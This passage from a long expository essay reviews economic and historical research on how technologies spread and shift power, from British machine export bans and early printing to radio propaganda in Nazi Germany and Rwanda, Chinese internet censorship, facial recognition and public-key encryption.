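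Acemoglu (2025), in *Nobel Lecture*, describes how such control can persist. A group that grows rich gains influence over how laws work in practice, and can use that influence to pass or preserve laws that keep it rich. The Civil War only partly ended the planters' control. They lost their legal ownership of people in 1865 but kept most of their land, and many former slaves farmed cotton on it for a share of the crop. Over the next few decades, Southern states took the vote from most of their black citizens.

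### Objections to *Power and Progress*

The book's argument becomes circular if one infers workers' power from whether they gained or lost. To avoid this, a historian must measure power separately from pay, as Naidu and Yuchtman did by counting prosecutions. The weavers' good years are the hardest to reconcile with the argument, because the weavers gained while they had few political rights.

Another objection is that nobody can reliably foresee what an invention will do. A government that wanted to protect workers in 1780 might have banned spinning factories, which would have prevented the weavers' best years. Acemoglu and Johnson answer that governments can encourage a general direction without predicting every result. According to The Irish Times' *Power and Progress*, a favourable review of the book, they propose subsidies for socially useful technologies, lower taxes on labour and higher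 taxes on capital. These measures need less foresight than a ban, but a government influenced by factory owners is unlikely to adopt them. Acemoglu and Johnson recognise this, so they also want stronger unions and civic organisations.

Some economists respond that industrial technology eventually made nearly everyone richer. Acemoglu and Johnson agree, but object to how long it took. They quote Joel Mokyr and his colleagues, who wrote that by many estimates wages took longer than an average working lifetime to catch up with productivity.

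### Britain's attempt to keep its machines

Britain also tried to stop other countries from getting its machines. From 1719 it was a crime to recruit skilled workers for foreign employers, and an artisan who ignored an official warning to come home could lose his British property and nationality. In 1774 and 1781 Parliament banned exports of textile machinery, and extended the ban to plans and models.

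People evaded both kinds of ban. Samuel Slater, who had apprenticed at a cotton mill in Derbyshire, sailed to New York in 1789 posing as a farm labourer. By the end of 1790 he had rebuilt Richard Arkwright's spinning machinery from memory in Rhode Island, with the help of local craftsmen. Arkwright had patented his first machine in 1769, so Britain's lead over the United States was about 21 years. Francis Cabot Lowell, a Boston merchant, toured British mills around 1811 and had a working power loom in Massachusetts by 1814. Others smuggled machines in pieces, hidden among permitted goods. The historian David Landes estimated that at least 2,000 skilled British workers were on the Continent by 1825.

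The bans treated machines and artisans alike, but a machine was little use without someone to set it up and repair it, and a good mechanic could build one without a drawing. The ban on artisans leaving also took away one of the few ways a skilled worker could escape a bad employer. Parliament repealed that ban in 1824 and allowed some machinery exports under licence the next year. It ended the remaining controls in 1843, partly because British machine makers wanted foreign customers.

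In the meantime, British firms used their lead to win markets. Cotton goods rose from 6% of British exports by value in 1784–1786 to 42% in 1814–1816. In India, where spinners had once been the most productive in the world, imports of British yarn and cloth put many of them out of work. The colonial government did not protect them with high tariffs.

### When machines arrive and how much people use them

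*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimates when 166 countries adopted each of 15 technologies over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and they adopted newer technologies faster.

Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, separated a technology's arrival from how much people use it once it is there. They studied 25 technologies in 139 countries. Leaving out their adjustments for income and general economic conditions, the method fits a curve of this form to each country's use of a technology:

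y = a + bt + c · ln(t − τ − D).

Here *y* is the logarithm of use, such as the number of computers or tons of steel, *t* is the year, *τ* is the year of invention, and *D* is the adoption lag in years. Use grows quickly just after a technology arrives and more slowly later, so the bend in the curve shows when it arrived. If one country's curve has the same shape as another's but starts 30 years later, its *D* is 30 years greater. The level, *a*, measures how intensively a country uses the technology after accounting for its late start, so a lower *a* keeps a country's curve permanently below another's.

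The lag averaged 42 years across all technologies, with averages for individual technologies ranging from 130 years for mechanical spindles to 6 for the internet. Britain's bans explain little of the lag for spindles, because Parliament lifted the last of them 64 years after the mule was invented. Comin and Mestieri compare a group of 17 rich countries, which they call Western although it includes Japan, with other countries. The gap between the two groups in when technologies arrive has narrowed, but the gap in how much they use them has widened. The figures below come from their fitted trends.

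| Year of invention | Typical lag, Western countries | Typical lag, other countries | Other countries' intensity of use, as a share of the Western level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1820 | 37 years | 79 years | 55% |
| 1920 | 17 years | 27 years | 33% |
| 1970 | 12 years | 16 years | 26% |

Lower incomes alone don't explain these gaps in use, because the method already allows for income. Average income in Western countries was 1.9 times that of other countries in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. In Comin and Mestieri's model, differences in adoption account for about three-quarters of that increase. Lags in adoption explain much of the divergence in the nineteenth century, and differences in intensity of use explain much of it in the twentieth.

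The estimates are uncertain because Comin and Mestieri usually infer the arrival date from the bend in the curve, and they had to discard about a third of their estimates as implausible or imprecise. They do not try to explain why use diverged, though they mention missing complements, such as roads for cars, and interest groups that use politics to restrict a technology. Even without restrictions, a general-purpose technology (one that many industries can use) may take decades to have much effect. The Bank of England's *How does technological progress impact work* notes that steam contributed little to British growth before 1830.

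Recent mobile networks may be an exception. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo) extended the data to 31 technologies and found that developing countries were at 98% of the level of advanced economies for 3G networks and 135% for 4G. But these figures count everyone who lives within reach of a signal, whether or not they own a phone or can afford to use it. For cellphones and the internet, average intensity in developing countries was less than half the level of advanced economies.

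In *Why Isn't the Whole World Developed?* (1987), Gregory Clark describes how cotton mills in Bombay and Shanghai could by 1910 buy the same British machinery as mills in Lancashire, yet one textile worker in New England did as much work as about six in India or China. Clark considered differences in training, management and equipment and thought none explained the gap. He attributed it to local culture, which other economists have found hard to accept because culture is difficult to measure. Whatever the cause, a country that got the machines did not automatically get the output or wages that went with them elsewhere.

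India's railways show that people may use a technology heavily and still have little control over it. By the early twentieth century India had one of the largest networks in the world, and Indians made hundreds of millions of journeys a year. But British investors and officials had decided where the lines would go, Indians had little say in how they were run, and the government could use them to move troops against a rebellion. India also depended on Britain for new engines, importing more than 12,000 British locomotives before independence in 1947 and building only about 700 of its own.

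## Printing and broadcasting

People can read a pamphlet or listen to a broadcast without controlling the technology, just as they could ride India's railways without controlling them. But printing presses also became fairly common, and by 1600 printers worked in hundreds of European towns under many different rulers. With radio, receivers became cheap enough for most households, while governments and a small number of companies kept control of the transmitters.

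### The spread of presses

Johannes Gutenberg was printing with movable type in Mainz by about 1450. He and the few others who knew the technique were craftsmen, and the powerful first came to them as customers. Some of the earliest surviving printed items are indulgences from 1454 and 1455, certificates the Church sold to people seeking remission of punishment for their sins.

Dittmar (2011), in *Information Technology and Economic Change*, used catalogues of early books to work out which European cities had a press by 1500. He found presses in 205 of 1,811 cities (11%), with an average adoption date of 1476. Printers preferred large cities. Among the cities with population figures for 1500, the 30% that had presses held 58% of the inhabitants.

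| Modern country | Cities with a press by 1500 | Cities in the data | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 56 | 406 | 14% |
| Germany | 40 | 245 | 16% |
| France | 39 | 341 | 11% |
| Spain | 24 | 265 | 9% |
| Netherlands | 11 | 60 | 18% |
| England | 3 | 165 | 2% |
| All 15 countries | 205 | 1,811 | 11% |

Printing spread even though printers kept the hardest part, casting type, fairly secret. No known instructions for it were published before 1540, so a city usually got a press when a trained printer moved there, much as Rhode Island got its spinning machinery from Samuel Slater. By 1600, more than 7,000 printing firms had operated in over 300 European cities (Dittmar 2013, *New media, firms, ideas, and growth*).

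The price of books fell by two-thirds between 1450 and 1500, but moving them was still expensive. One merchant family paid as much to send 21 books from Lyon to Medina del Campo in Spain as a skilled craftsman earned in 30 days. So a printer in Strasbourg who saw a market for a Wittenberg pamphlet usually reprinted it instead of ordering copies. This made pamphlets hard to suppress, because closing the shop that first printed one did not stop the reprints.

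Printing benefited many people besides the printers. Dittmar found that cities with early presses grew about 60% faster in the sixteenth century than otherwise similar cities, although they had grown no faster before. He thinks one reason is that printers sold hundreds of arithmetic textbooks and merchants' manuals, which taught townspeople to calculate interest and keep accounts. The advantage was largest in ports, where these skills were most profitable.

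### Presses and the Reformation

Martin Luther began his public quarrel with the Church in 1517, and by 1520 printers had probably sold some 300,000 copies of his works. Cities with presses turned Protestant more often than others, but they may also have been richer or better educated, and might have turned Protestant anyway. Rubin (2014), in *Printing and Protestants*, tried to separate the effect of the press from these differences using each city's distance from Mainz. Printers had spread outwards from Mainz, so nearby cities were more likely to get a press early for reasons that had little to do with their religious leanings.

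Some made-up figures show how the method works. Suppose that 60% of the cities near Mainz and 20% of those far away had a press by 1500, and that 50% of the near cities and 38% of the far ones became Protestant. If distance affected religion only through printing, then the 40-point difference in presses produced the 12-point difference in religion, so having a press raised a city's chance of becoming Protestant by 12/40, or 30 percentage points.

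Rubin estimated that a press by 1500 made a city at least 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1600. A draft of *Printing and Protestants* (Rubin 2012) had put the effect at 52.1 points. An earlier draft (Rubin 2011) gave 57.4 points for cities in the Holy Roman Empire within ten miles of a press, and a weaker effect elsewhere. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. The method also has a weakness that no adjustment entirely removes. Cities near Mainz were mostly German-speaking and were under an emperor who could not easily discipline local rulers. Both conditions would have helped Protestantism even without presses.

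The number of independent printers mattered too. Naked Capitalism's *Media, Markets and Institutional Change* (2015) describes a study of more than 190 cities and towns, 55 of which had printing before 1517. Cities with more printing firms later produced more Protestant works, even after the researchers controlled for the amount and subjects of each city's earlier printing. A lone printer who depends on the town council for work has good reason not to offend it, but a printer with competitors may lose customers to a bolder shop.

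Printing could persuade people, but in much of Germany the local lord decided the official religion. Davide Cantoni found in *Adopting a New Religion* that lords were more likely to introduce Protestantism once a strong neighbour had done so, because for much of the century it was unclear whether the emperor would tolerate it. He concluded that these calculations mattered more than access to preachers or knowledge of the new creed. His finding is compatible with Rubin's if pamphlets created the demand for Protestantism and lords decided whether it was safe to satisfy it.

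Protestant princes also took much of the gain, seizing monastic property and putting themselves in charge of the new churches. When peasants rose in 1525, printers issued at least 25 editions of their demands, the Twelve Articles, but the princes had better armies and killed tens of thousands of peasants. Printing had helped break Rome's control over half of Germany without giving peasants a way to resist their own lords.

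### Licensing and the Index

Rulers soon tried to regain control of the presses. In January 1535, after Protestants had put up posters attacking the Mass in Paris and other towns, Francis I of France forbade all printing on pain of death. He suspended the order within weeks. A total ban would have deprived him of printing too, and later governments preferred to license printers they trusted.

England controlled printing quite successfully. In 1557 Mary I gave the Stationers' Company, the London booksellers' guild, a near-monopoly of printing and the right to search for illegal presses, so the printers who enforced the rules also profited from them. A decree of 1586 confined printing to London and the two universities. Control was easier because England already had so few printing towns. When control collapsed in 1641, on the eve of the civil war, pamphlets multiplied, and one London bookseller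 collected some 22,000 books, pamphlets and newspapers over the next twenty years. Parliament later restored licensing but let it lapse in 1695.

The Catholic Church faced many more presses, most of which it did not control. Pope Paul IV issued the first Roman *Index of Prohibited Books* in 1559, and the Church maintained such lists until 1966. *Freedom of the Press?* (Becker, Pino and Vidal-Robert, 2021) matches the banned books with records of where and when they were printed. It finds that listing an author reduced the printing of his work and slowed both the spread of knowledge and the growth of the affected cities.

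*Catholic Censorship and the Demise of Knowledge Production in Early Modern Italy* (Blasutto and de la Croix, 2023) estimates that censorship reduced the output of Italian scholars by about 30%, measured by the average logarithm of their publications. About half of this came from the loss of books that other scholars would have learned from. The rest came from talented people choosing safer subjects, an effect that a count of banned books would miss. The estimate relies on a model of how scholars choose their subjects, so it is less direct than the finding about printing, but both suggest that censorship had a substantial effect.

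The Church's censorship worked much less well across borders. Printers in Geneva, Basel and Amsterdam kept printing what printers in Rome could not, and the first librarian of the Bodleian Library in Oxford used the *Index* as a guide to what to buy. Governments that censor the internet face a similar difficulty with foreign websites. The Church could control much of what Italians printed and read, but it could not restore the monopoly over religious teaching it had lost in northern Europe.

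### The late start of Ottoman-language printing

Printing in Ottoman Turkish, which used Arabic script, began almost three centuries after Gutenberg. Jewish refugees from Spain had set up a Hebrew press in Istanbul by about 1500, and Armenians and Greeks later printed there in their own scripts. But Ibrahim Müteferrika, a Hungarian convert to Islam, did not get permission to print in Turkish until 1727, and the permission excluded religious works.

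Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin (2012), in *The Political Economy of Mass Printing*, explain the delay by the sultans' need for legitimacy. Muslim religious scholars told people that the sultan deserved obedience, which made taxes cheaper to collect. The scholars' influence rested partly on their control over teaching and the copying of texts, and cheap books would have weakened that influence. Suppose a sultan raises 100 in taxes and spends 20 collecting them, leaving 80. If printing increased revenue to 110, but the scholars' lost influence raised collection costs to 35, he would keep only 75. He would be better off without printing, although his subjects might be richer with it.

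The theory also explains why the same sultans adopted gunpowder quickly, since cannon did not threaten the scholars, and why they allowed presses to print texts that Muslims could not read. By the eighteenth century, according to Coşgel and his co-authors, the sultans relied more on local notables and could risk offending the scholars. European rulers depended less on religious approval, and in any case no single ruler could have kept presses out of all of Europe.

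Schwartz (2017), in *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?*, points out that the story of an Ottoman ban on printing comes from European writers and that nobody has produced a decree imposing one. According to many accounts, Sultan Bayezid II banned printing in 1485 and Selim I renewed the ban in 1515, on pain of death. But in 1588 Sultan Murad III issued an order protecting merchants who imported printed books in Arabic script, which would be hard to explain if his predecessors had regarded printing as a capital crime.

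The legitimacy explanation doesn't require a formal ban, because a sultan can discourage something without a decree. But if few people tried to print in Turkish, low demand may explain the delay better. Many readers admired handwritten books, thousands of scribes produced them, and Arabic script needs far more pieces of type than Latin. Müteferrika's career fits both explanations. He printed only 17 titles, in small editions, and the historian Orlin Sabev calculated from Müteferrika's estate inventory that about 70% of the copies had sold. The business was modest but not hopeless, which suggests that someone could have started it earlier.

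### Why transmitters stayed few

Broadcasting favours a small number of senders for physical reasons. In open space, the power of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance, so a station needs four times the power to reach twice as far. Two stations on the same frequency also interfere with each other. Governments therefore had a good technical reason to license stations, and licensing let them decide who could broadcast. Illegal transmitters are also harder to hide than illegal presses, because anyone with a directional aerial can find a transmitter while it is broadcasting.

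Radio receivers can be small, any number can tune in to the same station, and they can be simpler when the transmitter is powerful. The playwright Bertolt Brecht complained in 1932 that radio only sent programs to listeners when it could have let them speak as well. Amateurs did talk to each other by radio, but they could not compete with a national network for an audience.

After Hitler took power in 1933, the German government had manufacturers build a standard cheap radio, the *Volksempfänger* or "people's receiver". The government held the price to 76 marks, about half that of comparable sets, partly by making firms and dealers accept low margins. A smaller model introduced in 1938 cost 35 marks. The number of licensed listeners rose from a little over 4 million in early 1933 to more than 12 million by 1939. The cheap sets could pick up some foreign stations, especially after dark, so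 the government made it a crime to listen to those stations when the war began.

### Radio and the Nazi vote

The Weimar Republic used radio against the Nazis before the Nazis used it. *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) covers both periods. German radio carried little politics until 1929, when it began broadcasting political news that favoured the government and kept the Nazis largely off the air. Hitler gained control of the network when he became chancellor on 30 January 1933, five weeks before the last election in which other parties could compete.

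Adena and colleagues compared changes in the vote between places with good and poor radio reception. Comparing radio owners with non-owners would have proved little, because owners were richer and more urban. To estimate reception, they predicted the signal strength in each place from the position and power of the transmitters and the terrain in between. Danning (2018) notes in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?* that they also used local subscription figures to check how strong a signal had to be before more people listened.

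The Nazi share of the national vote rose from 2.6% in 1928 to 18.3% in 1930 and about 37% in July 1932, then fell to 33% that November. Adena and colleagues found that the Nazi vote grew more slowly where people could receive the government's broadcasts. This effect reversed in March 1933, when the Nazis won 43.9% and controlled what the same stations broadcast to the same listeners.

That election was hardly free, since police and stormtroopers were arresting and beating the Nazis' opponents. But violence alone would not explain why the change was greater where radio reception was better, unless the violence was also worse there. The broadcasts later helped the party recruit members. They also led people to denounce more Jews to the authorities where antisemitism had long been strong, but fewer where it had been weak.

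Hitler needed only a few weeks to convert German radio to his own use, because his democratic predecessors had already built the network and attracted an audience. They had probably slowed his rise by centralising political broadcasting, but this also let him take over all of it at once.

### Radio in the Rwandan genocide

Between April and July 1994, Hutu extremists who had taken over Rwanda's government organised the killing of at least 500,000 members of the Tutsi minority. Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), a station founded by their political allies the year before, called Tutsis cockroaches and urged listeners to exterminate them. Many writers blame the station for turning ordinary people into killers, but its effect is hard to measure because its founders may have placed its two transmitters where people were already willing to kill.

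Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, used Rwanda's hills to deal with this problem. A hill between a village and a transmitter can block the signal, while a neighbouring village receives it clearly. He calculated coverage for 1,065 villages from digital maps, and measured participation by the number of people whom local courts later prosecuted. For each village he estimated

log(h) = βr + X′π + γ + ε.

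Here *h* is the number of people prosecuted, *r* is the share of the village with reception, *X* contains characteristics such as altitude and distance from the transmitter, *γ* allows for differences between the surrounding districts, and *ε* is everything else. The coefficient *β* measures how much participation increases with reception among similar villages in the same district.

An increase of one standard deviation in a village's RTLM coverage was associated with 12 to 13% more participation in the genocide. Reception of another station, which did not call for genocide, showed no such association. Yanagizawa-Drott estimated that RTLM caused about 51,000 of the 509,000 people prosecuted to take part, or 10%. Among militia members and organisers, he attributed the participation of about 6,000 to reception in their own villages and of another 16,000 to reception in neighbouring ones. This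 pattern would make sense if a few listeners took up the message and recruited others.

In *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2007), the political scientist Scott Straus had already disputed the broader claim that radio drove the genocide. In *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, he notes that people killed Tutsis in areas the station probably did not reach. Most of the killing also took place before early May, while the most extreme surviving broadcasts came later. He surveyed 210 convicted perpetrators who had confessed. Of the 176 who answered the question, about 85% said radio had not led them to join the attacks, and none gave it as the main reason. Most had joined after someone, usually a local official or a group of violent men, came and asked them.

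The convicted killers' denials carry some weight because, although killers may lie, a man who wants to excuse himself has reason to blame the radio. The objection based on geography is weaker. Straus relied on testimony that the transmitter on Mount Muhe was the less powerful of the two, but according to Yanagizawa-Drott's technical data, it had 1,000 watts and the one in the capital had 100. Straus also assumed in one test that mountainous regions had poor reception, and found that the killing began early in some of them, but the stronger transmitter stood on a mountain in that part of the country. The early killing there does not prove that radio caused it, however, because the region was also the extremists' political base.

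Danning raises a different objection, that people who could receive a station did not necessarily listen to it. In the median village, only 10% of the area had reception, and a fifth of villages had none. He also found that reception did not help to predict participation in villages left out of the calculation. This is a reason to distrust the exact figure of 51,000, but it does not prove that radio had no effect, because a modest effect can be hard to detect among the other differences between villages.

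Straus and Yanagizawa-Drott disagree less than they appear to. Even if RTLM caused a tenth of the participation, the rest had other causes. Straus accepts that the station prompted some attacks, helped extremist leaders coordinate and showed listeners who held power, but his later chapter, *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2019), still describes its effects as marginal and conditional. A radio station could help the government because the government also had soldiers, militias and officials in every village. The genocide ended when Tutsi-led rebels defeated the government's forces.

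### Spreading reception and spreading production

By 1939 most German households could listen to the radio, many owned a set, and a competent hobbyist could make one. Receivers had spread in all three senses distinguished earlier, but this gave listeners no control over the broadcasts. When a technology has separate equipment for sending and receiving, the spread of receivers can increase the power of whoever holds the transmitter.

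The number of independent senders a medium has is a better guide to whether it will strengthen those who already hold power than the number of people who can use it. Suppose a country has one government transmitter and a million radios. Another nine million radios would multiply the government's audience by ten without giving anyone a way to answer it. A hundred presses in towns under different rulers would instead give the government a hundred more printers to watch, many of them beyond its reach.

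Receivers can still help people resist when a rival has a transmitter within range. Danning cites research by Gagliarducci and colleagues, who used changes in sunspot activity to show that better BBC reception affected resistance in Italy late in the Second World War. Enikolopov and colleagues found that Russia's only independent television channel influenced support for opposition parties. But rival broadcasts sometimes have no effect, or an unintended one. Croatian villagers who could hear Serbian radio became more supportive of extreme Croatian nationalists. Crabtree and colleagues found no link between West German television and protests in East Germany.

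The press did not always remain open to many producers either. Steam-powered presses made newspapers much more expensive to start, which helps explain why Russell counted printing among the forces for central control. Magnetic tape, by contrast, let more people distribute recordings. In 1978 supporters of Ayatollah Khomeini, then in exile, spread his sermons through Iran by copying cassettes on ordinary recorders, although the Shah controlled radio and television. After the revolution Khomeini's government took over the broadcasting network and closed dozens of newspapers.

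## The internet, encryption and digital surveillance

Unlike broadcasting, the internet let anyone with a connection send as well as receive. In 1996 John Perry Barlow, a campaigner for online freedom, told the world's governments in his "Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace" that they had no means of enforcement he needed to fear. But messages still travelled through cables and servers, and governments could give orders to their owners.

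### The quick and the strong

In his 2013 essay *The Battle for Power on the Internet*, Bruce Schneier argues that technology magnifies everyone's power, but that different groups adopt it at different speeds. Dissidents, hackers and criminals are quick because they have no bureaucracy. Governments and large companies are slower, but they have more power to magnify. In Syria, for example, dissidents used Facebook to organise, and the government used it to work out whom to arrest.

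Schneier's claim reverses Russell's order, in which the powerful get a technique first. That order fits the internet's origins, since the American military paid for much of the early research, but Schneier's claim is about who first used the network to change the balance of power.

Schneier calls the delay before institutions catch up a "security gap", and he expects it to widen as technology changes faster. He says police took a decade to catch up with online criminals. However, the gap protects only people with the skill to exploit it. Most people accept default settings that both criminals and governments can take advantage of.

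His conclusion that the strong were winning does not follow just from the fact that they had more power to magnify. Suppose a protest movement has 1 unit of power and the government has 100. If the internet multiplies the movement's power by ten, the government goes from being 100 times as powerful to 10 times. If the government later uses the internet to raise its own power by half, it gains 50 units compared with the movement's nine, but it is still only 15 times as powerful. To regain its original advantage, it must either increase its original power tenfold or use the technology to weaken the movement directly, as the Syrian police did.

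In *The Quick vs. the Strong* (2017), Schneier still thought the trend favoured the strong, because a few companies controlled most devices and services and governments were writing more rules for the internet. He thought newer technologies could reverse this within another twenty years. In *The Paradox of Power in the Network Age* (2015), Rothkopf saw a more lasting difference between actors with large resources, who can dominate, and those on the fringes, who can mainly disrupt.

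### Mobile phones and protest in Africa

The number of Africans with access to a mobile phone rose from about 80 million in 1999 to 477 million in 2008. In *Liberation Technology*, Manacorda and Tesei (2019) asked whether this growth led to more protests. They divided the continent into squares about 55 kilometres across and compared squares within the same country between 1998 and 2012, using three databases of protests compiled from news reports.

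Phone companies often build first in cities, where people may protest more anyway. Manacorda and Tesei therefore used differences in lightning frequency, since lightning damages equipment and slows the spread of coverage. In areas with one standard deviation more lightning, coverage grew about a quarter of a percentage point less per year. Lightning was unrelated to protests before mobile phones arrived, which makes it more likely that its later effect on protests came only through phones.

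They found that phones increased protest in bad economic times. When a country's growth rate fell by four percentage points, protests per person rose by 8 to 23% more in a square with full coverage than in one with none, depending on the database. Phones had no effect in good times, and because most African economies were growing, they had no effect on average over the period. The effect was larger in non-democratic countries and where the state controlled the traditional media.

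Phones could encourage protest by spreading bad news or by letting people know that others will turn out. Surveys of individuals suggest that both happened. Microeconomic Insights' *Liberation Technology*, a later summary by the same economists, gives each about half the credit. Manacorda and Tesei also estimated that when the share of fellow citizens who protest rises by 10 percentage points, each person's own chance of protesting rises by about 6.5 points. Taken literally, this means that a grievance that brings out an extra 1% of people will bring out another 0.65% who follow them, then 0.42% who follow those, and so on, for a total of

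1 + 0.65 + 0.65² + ... = 1/(1 − 0.65) ≈ 2.9%.

A real protest would stop growing sooner if people became harder to persuade as it grew. But the calculation explains why a government might worry more about people learning that others are angry than about the anger itself.

Survey answers followed the same pattern as the news reports, which suggests the pattern isn't only due to news agencies hearing about more protests from places with phones. A more serious limitation is that the study counts protests but doesn't measure what they achieved. It also deals mostly with phones that could only make calls and send texts.

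### Mobile internet and confidence in government

Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya (2020), in *3G Internet and Confidence in Government*, studied 3G networks, which let people browse the web and watch videos on their phones. They combined coverage maps with Gallup surveys of 840,537 people in 116 countries from 2008 to 2017 and compared regions of the same country that got 3G at different times.

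In the average region, 3G reached another 39% of the population during the decade. This lowered confidence in the national government by 2.5 percentage points, from an average of 51%, and raised the share of people who thought the government was corrupt by 1.4 points, from 77%. If the whole effect fell on people who gained coverage, about one in sixteen of them lost confidence. Confidence had not been falling before 3G arrived. 3G also did not change people's confidence in the local police, whose work they could judge without the internet.

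Some of this disillusionment was justified. Reports of real corruption raised people's perception of corruption more in regions with 3G, and the least corrupt governments, such as Denmark's, became more popular as coverage grew. But in 33 European democracies, the average expansion of 3G reduced the governing party's vote share by 4.7 percentage points. Among opposition parties, only populists gained, with right-wing populists up 4.6 points and left-wing populists up 3.6. The internet evidently helped some outsiders win votes, but some of them may not have wanted to reduce anyone's power.

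3G reduced confidence in government only in countries that did not censor the internet. In countries that censored it, people also went online more when 3G arrived, but their opinion of the government did not fall. Fear may explain part of this, since about 80% of the interviews were face to face, and people under a repressive government may not admit to a stranger that they distrust it. Still, the result suggests that governments can let people use a network without losing much support if they control what people find there.

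### What Chinese censors removed

China runs the largest censorship programme. It blocks many foreign websites, which leaves most Chinese users on domestic sites whose owners must obey the government. Software on these sites rejects posts containing banned words, but people easily get round it, for example by writing the Chinese for "river crab", which sounds like the word for "harmony", the official slogan. Human censors then read what remains. *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2013) reports that a single site might employ up to 1,000 of them.

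King, Pan and Roberts built a system that downloaded posts from 1,382 Chinese sites before the censors reached them, then checked which had disappeared. In the first half of 2011 they collected about 3.7 million posts on 85 topics and analysed a random sample of 127,283. The censors removed about 13% of posts overall, mostly within a day.

To find out what the censors were looking for, the researchers identified 87 bursts of discussion and the event behind each one. They then compared the percentage of posts that censors removed during each burst with the percentage they removed on the same topic at other times. For events that involved protests or might lead to them, the removal rate was on average 27 percentage points higher during bursts. For government policies it was 1 point lower on average, and for other news 4 points lower. Posts that bitterly criticised the state were no more likely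 to be removed than posts that praised it.

Censors removed some posts that did not oppose the government. After the Fukushima nuclear accident, a false rumour that iodine in salt protected against radiation sent crowds in Zhejiang province out to buy salt, and censors removed posts about it. On a local site, they deleted every post supporting Chen Fei, an environmental campaigner who had the central government's favour but also a record of organising people.

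The censors thus focused on the kind of coordination that Manacorda and Tesei found that phones encourage. They could tolerate complaints from people who did not know how many others would act on them, and complaints about local officials may have been useful to the leadership. But King and colleagues could not observe what people were too frightened to write or which bloggers the police arrested. The government also became less tolerant after 2011. In September 2013, China's highest court and prosecutors announced that people could go to prison for a defamatory post if 500 others shared it.

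### Free access to uncensored news

Chinese users can get past blocks on foreign websites with software that routes their traffic through another country. Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, tested the effect of making this access free. Their experiment involved 1,800 university students in Beijing, according to Quartz's *Access to the uncensored media changes Chinese views*. It gave some students free access to the uncensored internet, temporarily encouraged some of these to read foreign news, and followed them for 18 months.

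Access to the uncensored internet did not by itself lead students to seek out politically sensitive news, but those who were encouraged to read it did so and continued after the encouragement ended. According to SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a Stanford research brief, newly exposed students were 42.4% more likely to know about protests in Hong Kong and 64% more likely to consider studying abroad. They also became more pessimistic about China's economy and government. But they passed little of what they learned to other students, and Chen and Yang calculated that censorship could survive even if many citizens gained uncensored access.

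The students had grown up with domestic sites that met most of their needs, so they may not have known what they were missing. By contrast, when China suddenly blocked Instagram during the 2014 Hong Kong protests, many people who already used it got software to reach it again, and some then visited other blocked sites, according to William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts (2018) in *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information*. A censor may therefore do better to block a foreign service before it becomes popular.

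### Facial recognition and unrest

Facial recognition lets the police identify people who are already on the street, and people who expect to be identified may stay at home. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) studied whether facial recognition reduces unrest in China. Its data included 9,267 episodes of unrest from 2014 to 2020 and nearly 3 million government contracts, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China's authoritarian regime stay in control*.

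Local police bought more facial recognition software, and more high-resolution cameras to supply it with images, in the three months after an episode of unrest. To check that unrest caused the purchases, Beraja and colleagues used local weather, which affects whether people gather outdoors but should not otherwise change what the police buy. The results were similar.

Finding out whether the software then reduced unrest was harder. Police buy it where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison might show that places with more of it had more protests. Beraja and colleagues asked instead whether weather that usually encourages unrest did so less in places that had already bought a lot of the software. In simplified form, the relationship is

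u = βw + θwk + other factors,

where *u* is unrest, *w* is how favourable the weather is to it, and *k* is the amount of facial recognition the local police had bought up to the previous quarter. The effect of favourable weather is then β + θk. If the software works, θ is negative, and good protest weather brings out fewer people as *k* rises. They found this pattern for software bought by the police, but not for AI that other government departments had bought.

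There is fairly good evidence that something about the police's purchases reduced unrest. It is less clear that the software alone did so, since the same police forces also bought better cameras and reorganised their staff. The measure of unrest also relies on news reports, and a local government that invests in surveillance may get better at keeping protests out of the news.

The purchases also helped the industry. Two years after a firm won its first police contract in an area with recent unrest, it had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6%. Many of these were for commercial customers. Such firms also became three times as likely to start exporting. Beraja and colleagues argue that repression funds innovation and innovation makes repression more effective, though they do not claim that China's stability rests mainly on AI. In this case,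 using a capability for control also helps to extend the lead.

Governments that cannot develop such systems can buy them. In September 2025 journalists and human rights groups published findings from more than 100,000 leaked documents of Geedge Networks, a Chinese company linked to Fang Binxing, an architect of China's system for blocking foreign sites. The documents describe sales to Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Pakistan and Myanmar of equipment for filtering and monitoring internet traffic. Pakistan had earlier used equipment from Sandvine, a Canadian company. Surveillance technology is spreading, but mostly among governments.

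Language models may also reduce the need for human readers, a large expense in the censorship that King and colleagues observed. In February 2025 OpenAI said it had banned accounts that used ChatGPT to help write code and sales material for a social media monitoring tool. The users claimed the tool sent reports on protests in Western countries to Chinese authorities, but OpenAI had not verified this.

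### Encryption and why wealth does not break it

Encryption, which scrambles messages so that only the intended recipient can read them, turned out differently. Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to write in code first had to agree on a secret key, which was awkward if they had never met. Public-key encryption solved this problem. British intelligence discovered it first, through work by James Ellis in 1970 and Clifford Cocks in 1973, but kept it secret. American academics published their own versions in 1976 and 1977. The British government was only a few years ahead and made little use of its lead.

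A toy version of RSA, the best-known method, uses the prime numbers 3 and 11. The recipient publishes their product, 33, together with the number 3, and keeps the number 7 secret. To send the message "4", the sender calculates 4³ = 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. The recipient raises 31 to the seventh power, divides by 33, and gets a remainder of 4. An eavesdropper who can split 33 into 3 and 11 can easily work out the secret number. Real systems use products hundreds of digits long, which nobody knows how to split in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer. (A large quantum computer could do it, so software makers have begun to adopt replacements.)

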